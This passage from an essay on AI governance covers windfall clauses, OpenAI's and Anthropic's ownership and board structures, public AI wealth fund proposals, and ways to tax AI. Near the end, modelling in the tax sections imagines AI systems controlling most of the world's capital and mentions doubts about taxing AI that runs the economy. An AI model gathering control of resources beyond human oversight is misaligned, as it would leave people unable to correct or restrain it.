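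The threshold is so high that Corvane's owners, with their $100 billion a year, would owe nothing. The schedule also applies to each company separately, so ten companies making $300 billion each would owe $18 billion between them on the same total profit. The clause is insurance against a single winner, and would do little if a whole industry grew rich while everyone else's wages fell.

The clause is attractive because it costs little at the start. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of making that $3 trillion, the expected cost of the promise is under $4 billion, and in return the company might get goodwill from governments and from the researchers it wants to hire. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that this would also make the clause lawful. Directors of an American company may give its money to charity, and courts seldom second-guess them if they had a sensible business reason.

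Collecting the money later would be harder. A public announcement gives nobody the right to sue, so the company would have to sign a contract with someone who had both a reason to enforce it and the money for a long court case. The company could move its profits to a business the contract didn't cover, or spend so heavily on research that it reported little profit for years while its share price soared. A company earning 2.5% of the world's output would also have enormous influence over the government whose courts had to enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues took evasion seriously, and a carefully written contract could close some of these gaps, but it couldn't guarantee that a court would still have the power to enforce it.

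No frontier developer seems to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried something related by changing who owns the company and who chooses its board.

### OpenAI's caps

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders to pay. By 2019 it wanted far more computing power than donors would fund, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. In 2023 it reportedly agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have raised a cap of 100 times to more than 600 times within a decade.

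In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 abolished the caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares worth about 26% of the company and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. It also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

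Whether the public gained or lost by this depends on how much the company ends up being worth. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees collect $1 trillion between them, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
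| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the foundation if OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. (This leaves out the right to extra shares, which would help the foundation in the last row, and new investors, who would dilute its stake.) Below that value, the foundation is better off under the new arrangement, and it has something now instead of a claim on a distant future. Above it, the caps would have given the foundation much more, most of all if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, which is the case a windfall clause is for.

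Altman said that caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not once there were many strong competitors. This has some merit, since competition makes extreme profits less likely, and investors would probably have put in less money with the caps in place. But if extreme profits had become so unlikely, a high cap would have cost investors very little. That they wanted it removed suggests some of them still thought such profits were plausible, although later investors had lower caps, which could have taken effect much sooner.

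### What the foundation has

OpenAI's latest tax filing shows the foundation's holdings under the new arrangement. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These holdings make it the largest American charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

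The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.02% of what it owned in December. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation doesn't count as one. It held its new shares for only the last two months of 2025, though, and it can't easily spend shares in a company that isn't listed on a stock market.

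That may change if OpenAI goes public. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company submitted a confidential draft of a listing document in June 2026 without deciding when to go ahead. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. A listing would let the foundation sell shares to fund grants, but it would also bring in many more shareholders with an interest in the next quarter's results.

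On paper, the foundation fully controls the company because it chooses every director. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly everyone on the company's board also sat on the foundation's. A director who approved a risky product launch for the company would have to overrule that decision as a foundation board member acting for the public.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and took a different route. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. The prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before such a sale, divides its shares into five classes, which Financial Express and NDTV Profit summarised:

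| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all the shares |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
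| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a board with seven seats, four filled by the trust and three by the general vote. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so they decide who gets those three seats even if every other Class A shareholder votes for somebody else. Public shareholders get part of the profits but very little say, and Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock, and Google, with 13.4%, have no general vote.

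The founders decide among themselves by majority, with one vote each, so any four of them can direct the whole 50.1%. Their listed holdings are about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company, including stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, only votes on behalf of other people. According to the prospectus, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the founders' voting power will not shrink with their economic stake. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but even if they gave away nearly all of it, they could still win every general vote.

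Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to stop anyone's financial interests from deciding everything. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reported that the trust could then choose one of five directors and that its powers would grow over time. Since February 2026, it has had the right to choose a majority. The existing trustees appoint new ones to one-year terms, which can be renewed indefinitely. One of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

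The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do so. It also has no say over ordinary product decisions, except through the directors it has chosen.

### Could anyone overrule the trust?

Critics doubted from the start that the trust was as strong as it looked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers, that Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be, and that Amazon and Google might hold much of the stock. The critic then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that it specified the voting thresholds and contained nothing alarming. The critic called this "a small positive update", but the main worries remained.

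The listing has largely removed the worry about Amazon and Google, since neither has a general vote, but it has raised a new one about the founders and employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little that is specific to AI safety. Zinner's reading is milder, since the trust kept its four seats after the listing. Both can be right, because the trust chooses most of the board today but may keep that power only as long as the founders and employees are content with how the trust uses it.

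Anthropic argues that somebody has to protect the mission from investors, and that seven people who have worked together for years are safer than one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Once most of Anthropic's founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups that face election in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It would then take several years for a hostile buyer to gain control, or for ordinary shareholders to remove a bad board.

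If the trustees decide by majority, three of them can choose most of the board, and four founders can decide nearly everything that goes to a shareholder vote. Dividing control among these seven people is better than giving it to one, but seven is still a small number. None of them answers to the public, and most of the safeguards described earlier against a coup inside an AI company depend on someone outside the company being able to say no.

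### The fund and its missing rules

Anthropic committed to sharing its wealth long after it created its trust. In October 2026 it promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which could make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. Faisal values the fund's stake of about 847 million Class N shares at roughly $80 billion, or $95 a share. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

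The starting point for the 50% rises is the $83 offer price, and the first threshold is about $124.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. What comes after that depends on how one reads "every 50%". If each threshold is 50% above the last one, the next are about $187, $280, $420 and $630. A tenfold rise, to $830 a share, would pass five thresholds, and the fund could have

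5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%

If each step is instead 50% of the original $83, there is a threshold every $41.50. The same tenfold rise would pass eighteen thresholds, and the fund could have 41%. The first reading seems more likely, because few boards would offer to give away two fifths of a company. But the published descriptions fit either reading.

At $830 a share, the whole company would be worth about $14 trillion. The fund would then hold $2.1 trillion on the first reading and $5.8 trillion on the second, assuming it had spent nothing and other new shares hadn't diluted it. If the board chose not to add anything, the fund would hold $0.7 trillion. So most of the promise is at the board's discretion. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted in October that the company hadn't explained whether the stake had a ceiling, how it would run the fund or who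 could receive money from it.

Holding shares does solve one problem with the windfall clause, which is that a company can keep its reported profit low. If the company's share price rises anyway, the fund's value rises too.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic therefore decides how the fund spends money, unless it signs that power away, and Anthropic's board is responsible for the decision. The company says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions, but sending cash to chosen populations could still win Anthropic a lot of support. The OpenAI Foundation is at least a separate charity with its own legal duties.

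Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes once the founders' and employees' pledges are included, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* gives the same figure. The donors choose the causes. The company matches gifts of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch's interviews, as relayed by UA.News, suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Those may be excellent causes, but if AI makes most people's labour worthless, a few thousand employees in San Francisco will have a great deal of influence over who gets help.

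### Two ways of dividing control

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership set aside for the public | About 26% in October 2025, with rights to more | 5%, with more if the board chooses, plus personal pledges |
| Who spends that money | The foundation's board | Anthropic, or the individual donors |
| Who picks the directors | The foundation picks all of them | The trust picks four, the founders in effect pick three |
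| Who watches from outside | State attorneys general, because the foundation is a charity | A trust that appoints its own members |

OpenAI has set aside much more of its ownership than Anthropic has, and public officials have some authority over the charity that holds it. Anthropic has separated the people who choose most of its directors from the people who run the company, which OpenAI had hardly done when it restructured. OpenAI's arrangement looks better for sharing the money, but Anthropic's is probably better for stopping a reckless chief executive, as long as the founders don't interfere with the trust.

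Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, but neither gives customers, or people who might lose their jobs, any right to enforce its public purpose. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over whether directors have balanced profit and purpose properly, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the offer price, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Even a shareholder who can sue will probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it. Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lead it to give up profitable opportunities, which the law allows but does not require.

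### When a board used its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board was legally entitled to do this, and the investors had no vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

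Critics of these structures think this settles the argument. The board had all the formal power it needed, yet it lost to the staff and the largest investor in less than a week. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, so they stood to lose a lot of money if the sale fell through.

Defenders can answer that the board handled Altman's firing badly. It never gave the staff a clear account of what he had done. A law firm that later investigated found a breakdown in trust, but didn't find that the directors had acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. So we don't know what would have happened if they had published strong evidence of a danger and asked the staff to support them.

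I don't think this answer fully rescues the structure, because an overseer should expect to act on incomplete evidence and against a popular leader.

A board that can act only when the staff agree with it is a weak check on a company whose staff own shares. The employees' refusal worked much like the soldiers' refusal in Seoul, but it defeated the body that was supposed to represent the public.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought the same thing could happen there. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported her view two weeks after the crisis. No public dispute has tested the trust since then. If one did, the trust's opponents would include founders with a majority of the general vote and employees with valuable shares. Suppliers would matter too. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual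 commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, and nearly all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but says this doesn't show that anyone has used those rights to apply pressure.

Automation could weaken employees' threats to resign, just as it would weaken a strike. A conscientious trust could then remove a chief executive without destroying the company, but a bad board could ignore its staff's objections just as easily.

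### Promises that companies can rewrite

Ben & Jerry's is an older case. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, according to Fortune (2026), though the dispute can hardly explain all of that fall. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling in the territories, and later spun off its ice cream brands. The independent board legally existed throughout, but it couldn't stop Unilever from selling the business it was meant to protect.

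Pledges with no board to enforce them have been weaker still. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, then removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. The team responsible for this work broke up in May 2024, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned, saying the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Anthropic narrowed its security rules in May 2025, about a week before announcing that it had put its stricter level of protection into effect. The rules no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the relevant systems.

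Companies have a reasonable case for being able to change such rules. They wrote many of them before they knew what the technology would look like, and a promise that made sense in 2018 can be useless or harmful a few years later. A company that holds back alone may also let a less careful rival take the lead. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic takes this view of slowing down AI development. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. But a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason of this kind, and its own directors usually judge whether the reason is good enough.

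The OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business held up best of these promises, because people outside the company could enforce it. OpenAI made a serious attempt to end that control but couldn't easily do so, since charity law restricts what a nonprofit may do with its assets and two attorneys general had the power to object. The attorneys general didn't save the profit caps, and the control they preserved may be worth less than it looks while the same people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business.

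Anthropic could copy that feature fairly easily by making the 2% additions to its fund automatic, moving the fund into an independent charity, and publishing a contract that lets the charity sue for the shares. On the more cautious reading of the thresholds, those additions would be worth about $1.4 trillion after a tenfold rise. The share price is now below the first threshold, so the promise would cost the shareholders nothing yet. They would probably be much less willing to make it at $830 a share.

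## Should the public own part of the AI industry?

A government can tax an AI company's profits or take some of its shares rather than rely on shareholders to give money voluntarily. In 2026, American politicians and executives proposed public stakes of 5% to 50%. Taxes and shares can give people the same amount of money, but people who own shares can do more if the money stops.

### The same $500, paid five ways

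Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over the machines that produce it. Their ranking is easiest to see with Corvane, the imaginary nanofactory company that earns one family $100 billion a year. If half of that went to the country's 100 million households, each would get $500 a year under any of these schemes:

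| Scheme | Where the $500 comes from | What a household can do if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The family gives it away | Ask the family to reconsider |
| Universal basic income | Parliament taxes Corvane and pays everyone cash | Vote for a different parliament |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns half of Corvane and pays out the dividends | Vote for a government that will use the state's shares |
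| Universal basic capital | Each household owns shares in Corvane | Vote at the shareholders' meeting, sue or sell |
| Basic capital with switches | Each household owns particular nanofactories | Turn them off |

A fund gives more control than a basic income partly because shareholders still collect dividends if a company like Corvane moves abroad, while its old government may lose the power to tax it. This ranking by control isn't strict, though. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund voting one large block of shares might give citizens more say than millions of small shareholders voting separately.

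They share some of the worry that a state might stop supporting people whose labour it no longer needed, but think it may be too fatalistic. Rich people already police one another, since their taxes pay for the courts that punish those among them who cheat. This could continue indefinitely, or it could break down after a shock, leaving people who have no capital with nothing to fall back on.

The switches would replace strikes by letting the owners of automated factories stop production, as workers can now by staying at home. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would be very dangerous. A shutdown might also be brief. If 30% of households switched off their nanofactories, the remaining machines, doubling daily, would replace the lost capacity in about twelve hours.

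People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that the state should buy shares for them. Trammell and Ho argue that many people would save too little because they are used to living on wages. A large fund can also buy into private companies that small savers can't. Their most interesting argument is that concentrated ownership might endanger everyone, including people who had saved sensibly, if a few owners could use their machines to dominate politics. Spreading the shares would then protect other people as well as the new shareholders.

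### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a sovereign wealth fund to own half the shares in large AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. (A nanofactory run by AI might count as advanced robotics.) A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

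Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing owner's stake. It would do this separately for each class of share. At Anthropic, the fund would apparently get half of the founders' special votes and half of the votes the trust uses to choose four directors. The trust could not then choose those directors without the fund's agreement.

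Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need other shareholders' votes to pass one. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this hurt the other shareholders, who couldn't sue over it. Public benefit corporations have a much weaker duty.

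The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. They couldn't own shares in the companies or have worked for one of them in the previous two years, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, since President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 despite a similar rule.

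Sanders's office valued the fund at about $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, or about $20,600 for each of 340 million people. The bill allows the fund to pay out 5% of its average value each year, less its running costs. Before those costs, that is about $1,030 per person. A more cautious 4% payout would be $824.

It isn't clear where this money would come from. Shares produce cash only if the company pays dividends or the owner sells, and many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. To cover it from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, because the other shareholders would get the same amount. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares. If the fund did sell 5% of its holdings every year instead, its stake would fall from 50% to about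 30% within a decade, and the public would lose the votes attached to those shares.

### Altman's 5%

Sam Altman also wants the public to own shares in AI companies, but he told Sanders in a private meeting that he couldn't support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). In April, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in both frontier developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

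By July, Altman had suggested that every leading American developer contribute 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. The stakes would be far too small to give the government control, and the plan would probably need approval from Congress. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware.

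If OpenAI were the only contributor, the fund would be tiny. A 5% stake in the company was worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or $125 per American, and a 4% payout would give each person $5 a year. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* counts six contributors (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) and estimates the fund at about $800 billion.

| | Sanders | Altman, if all six join |
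|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 50% | 5% |
| How the public gets it | A compulsory tax paid in new shares | Companies contribute shares |
| Control | Half the votes, and seats on the board | Well short of government control |
| Value | $7 trillion | $800 billion |
| Value per person | $20,600 | $2,350 |
| Yearly payment at 4% | $824 | $94 |

Neither payment would replace a wage, but both would grow with the value of the companies. A tenfold rise would turn Altman's $94 into $940 and Sanders's $824 into $8,240. If AI took most people's jobs, these companies would probably be worth far more, so the fund would work a little like insurance. It would work badly if the profits went to companies outside the fund, such as the owners of land, energy or factories.

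Sanders's plan would also redistribute far more than the yearly payments suggest. If households bore the whole $7 trillion loss in proportion to the publicly traded shares they own, people in the poorest half, who hold about 1% of those shares, would each lose about $400 and gain a claim worth $20,600. This estimate leaves out pension funds, through which many middle-income people would lose more.

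### Popular with voters, stuck in committee

The U.S. Senate sent Sanders's bill, S. 4825, to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. In August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed no further action and no other sponsor. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

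The public seems much more supportive. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% of the 1,690 American adults surveyed by the polling company Verasight supported forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. The margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about two percentage points, but the wording of the question probably affects the result more. Stanciuc lists wording effects among the reasons for caution. People who like the idea of a fund might feel differently when told that their pension owns shares in Nvidia.

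David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, disliked the bill but acknowledged that it resonated with people, including conservatives, according to Fortune (2026). He blamed AI executives for hyping the technology's risks without explaining its benefits.

Trump is interested in something looser. He ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported that none existed by June 2026. His advisers are divided in a way that fits Trammell and Ho's ranking. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Bessent's version is closer to universal basic capital, though it would leave out most adults.

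Meanwhile the US government has been buying shares without setting up a fund to hold them. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since Trump returned to office, worth around $30 billion. The largest chip investment was $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel. The value of that stake rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complains that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

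### Alaska's cheques and Norway's budget

Alaska and Norway both invested oil revenue in shares, but they spend the returns differently. Alaska sends residents a yearly cheque, while Norway puts the money into the government's budget, where it helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. Trammell and Ho compare Norway's approach to universal basic services. A cheque is harder to cut quietly because everybody notices when it shrinks. Services may be worth more to someone who is ill, but few patients know how much of their care the fund pays for.

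Alaskans' annual dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. Much of the variation is due to politics. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators can spend the earnings, and each year they decide how much goes to residents and how much to the state's own budget. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could do so, despite the dividend formula in the law.

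Alaska's experience is a fairly good answer to the fear that politicians will raid a public fund. The state constitution protected the fund's principal, and politicians didn't take it. They did take much of the dividend, which had no such protection. Sanders's bill protects neither as firmly, because a later Congress could repeal it, and Congress would have to approve the payout each year and choose between cheques and services. An automatic payout would be safer.

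Norway relies more on separating the government from the companies it invests in. Its fund invests only abroad, can't hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company, and spreads its money across thousands of them. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year. Hill and Menke put the fund at $2.2 trillion and report that it now contributes more to Norway's budget than oil does. A Norwegian minister therefore has little reason to favour any particular company in the portfolio, and one industry's collapse wouldn't ruin the fund.

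Unlike Norway's fund, an American AI fund would begin with large stakes in a few domestic companies. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that such companies are very different from the industries behind most sovereign wealth funds. They are, but a fund could reduce the difference by gradually selling AI shares and buying a broad mix of other investments. This would give it a steadier income but fewer votes in AI companies, so the Norwegian model should appeal less to people who want the fund mainly for control than to people who want it for the money.

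The government would also have to decide whether the fund should be permanent. Hill and Menke describe Altman's version as a trust that would eventually run out, though other reports compare it with Alaska's permanent fund. Suppose the shares gain 10% a year. If the government sells a tenth of the original $800 billion stake each year, it raises about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or $4,100 per person, and the fund is then empty. If it pays out 4% of the fund a year instead, each person gets only about $1,240 over the same period, but the fund is still worth $1.4 trillion at the end. A lasting fund is much better for a child, who can wait for later payments, than for somebody who has just lost her job.

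### Taxing what people spend

A government that owns no shares can still tax the industry, though it may need different taxes from the ones it uses now. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood expect that as machines gradually replace workers, the best tax will shift from one on wages to one on consumption and then, if AI systems come to control most resources, to one on the machines themselves.

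Rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on labour can ever raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share of income and ε measures how much less people work when tax reduces their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets a third of income, the maximum is 50% of output. If capital gets 90%, the maximum falls below 10%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of output, and a tax on wages alone could not raise that much if the capital share exceeded about 71%.

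Korinek and Lockwood would tax people's spending while people still buy most of what the economy produces. A constant tax on consumption reaches money from any source, including inherited wealth, without reducing the reward for saving. Suppose a woman has $1,000 earning 5% interest and faces a 25% sales tax. She can buy $800 of goods now or $840 of goods in a year, which is still 5% more. A tax on her interest would reduce that gain, so people would save less and the economy would build fewer machines.

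Sales taxes are often criticized because poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by giving everyone an equal payment from the revenue. With a 25% tax, someone who buys $10,000 of goods pays $2,500 and someone who buys $1 million of goods pays $250,000. If everyone receives $20,000, the first person is $17,500 better off. However, a billionaire who reinvests everything avoids the tax for now and keeps control of a growing fortune, so the tax redistributes consumption without reducing the power that comes with wealth.

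Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, such as a monopolist's excess profit or the income from unimproved land. The government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment. But rents are hard to recognise, because a company that has made very large profits will say they were its reward for taking a risk, which is sometimes true.

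Nanofactories would make a consumption tax harder to collect. Korinek and Lockwood warn that high rates encourage people to make things at home, where there is no sale to tax. Today that means washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. A household with a nanofactory could make the dishwasher itself, so the government would have to tax the feedstock, the electricity or the design instead.

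### Taxing machines that nobody consumes from

Taxes on spending would also fail if people stopped being the main customers. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy in which AI systems own or control nearly all the capital and use most of the output to build more machines. The few people who own the AI already have everything they want to buy. The government has to tax the capital itself to get anything for the rest of humanity.

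They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. The more people take this year, the less will be there to grow. If the capital stock is K, the AI multiplies it by g each year after its own spending, and the tax rate is τ, people receive τgK and the remaining (1 − τ)gK grows further. Suppose K is $100 trillion and g is 1.2:

| Tax rate | People receive in year 1 | In year 10 | In year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
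| 4% | $4.8 trillion | $17 trillion | $71 trillion |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $17 trillion | $11 trillion |

Which is better depends on how much people care about year 20. Economists represent this with a discount factor, β, the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. Korinek and Lockwood also assume that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. The part of people's total well-being that depends on the tax rate is then

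ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking a larger share every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The sum is greatest when

τ = 1 − β

If people value next year at 96% of this year, the best tax rate is 4%. A more impatient society should tax more. The growth rate, g, doesn't affect the best rate under this assumption, because faster growth makes waiting more rewarding but also makes future people richer and less in need of help, and the two effects cancel. Korinek and Lockwood think a different assumption fits the evidence better. Under that assumption, the second effect is stronger and the best rate in this example is about 11%.

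Under this rule, a society that cared equally about every future year would set the rate at almost zero and keep putting off collecting the returns. The model also treats humanity as one long-lived person, so it doesn't account for the possibility that someone who is hungry in year 1 may not live to year 20. It also assumes that a government can still collect taxes from AI systems that run the economy, which people worried about losing control doubt.

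A public fund faces the same choice between spending and growth. Korinek and Lockwood find that a nonprofit using AI for humanity's benefit should also spend a fraction 1 − β of its resources each year. Sanders's 5% payout would therefore suit a slightly less patient public than a 4% payout. Korinek and Lockwood see wealth funds and basic capital mainly as a way to insure people before anyone knows how much AI will be worth.

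### How to tax a token

Some people would rather tax AI directly by charging for each token. Korinek and Lockwood support this as a form of consumption tax, provided that only final customers pay it. They would collect it through value added tax (VAT), which most rich countries already charge. A family that pays for a chatbot would pay the tax, while an accounting firm would claim it back and its clients would pay tax on the accounts it prepares.

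A tax on computing hardware, by contrast, would make data centres more expensive to build. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve it for an economy run by AI systems. They make the same distinction between taxing a robot and taxing the cleaning it does in somebody's home.

The tax should be a percentage of the price. A fixed charge of 50 cents per million tokens would have added less than 2% to the price of GPT-4 in 2023, but it would have more than quadrupled the price of GPT-4o mini sixteen months later. Companies could also avoid a fixed charge by redesigning their models to use fewer, longer tokens.

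Collecting even a percentage would be hard in some cases. A free chatbot funded by advertising has no price to tax. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home buys a computer and electricity but no tokens. A self-employed designer can claim that the whole family's subscription is for work. Foreign sellers are less of a problem, since the European Union already makes them charge VAT on digital services sold to its residents. The United States has no VAT, so it would have to create one or rely on the states' sales taxes.

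Even a well-enforced token tax would raise little at first. If American households spent $50 billion a year on AI, a 10% tax would bring in $5 billion, or about $15 per person. Most of AI's value will probably reach people through other products, such as cheaper insurance or better medicine. A general consumption tax would cover those products automatically, and officials wouldn't have to decide what counts as AI.

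### An owner that writes the rules

Many critics of public ownership fear that the government would go easy on companies it owned. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, giving Washington a reason to help the company grow. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears that the government would never let the companies fail.

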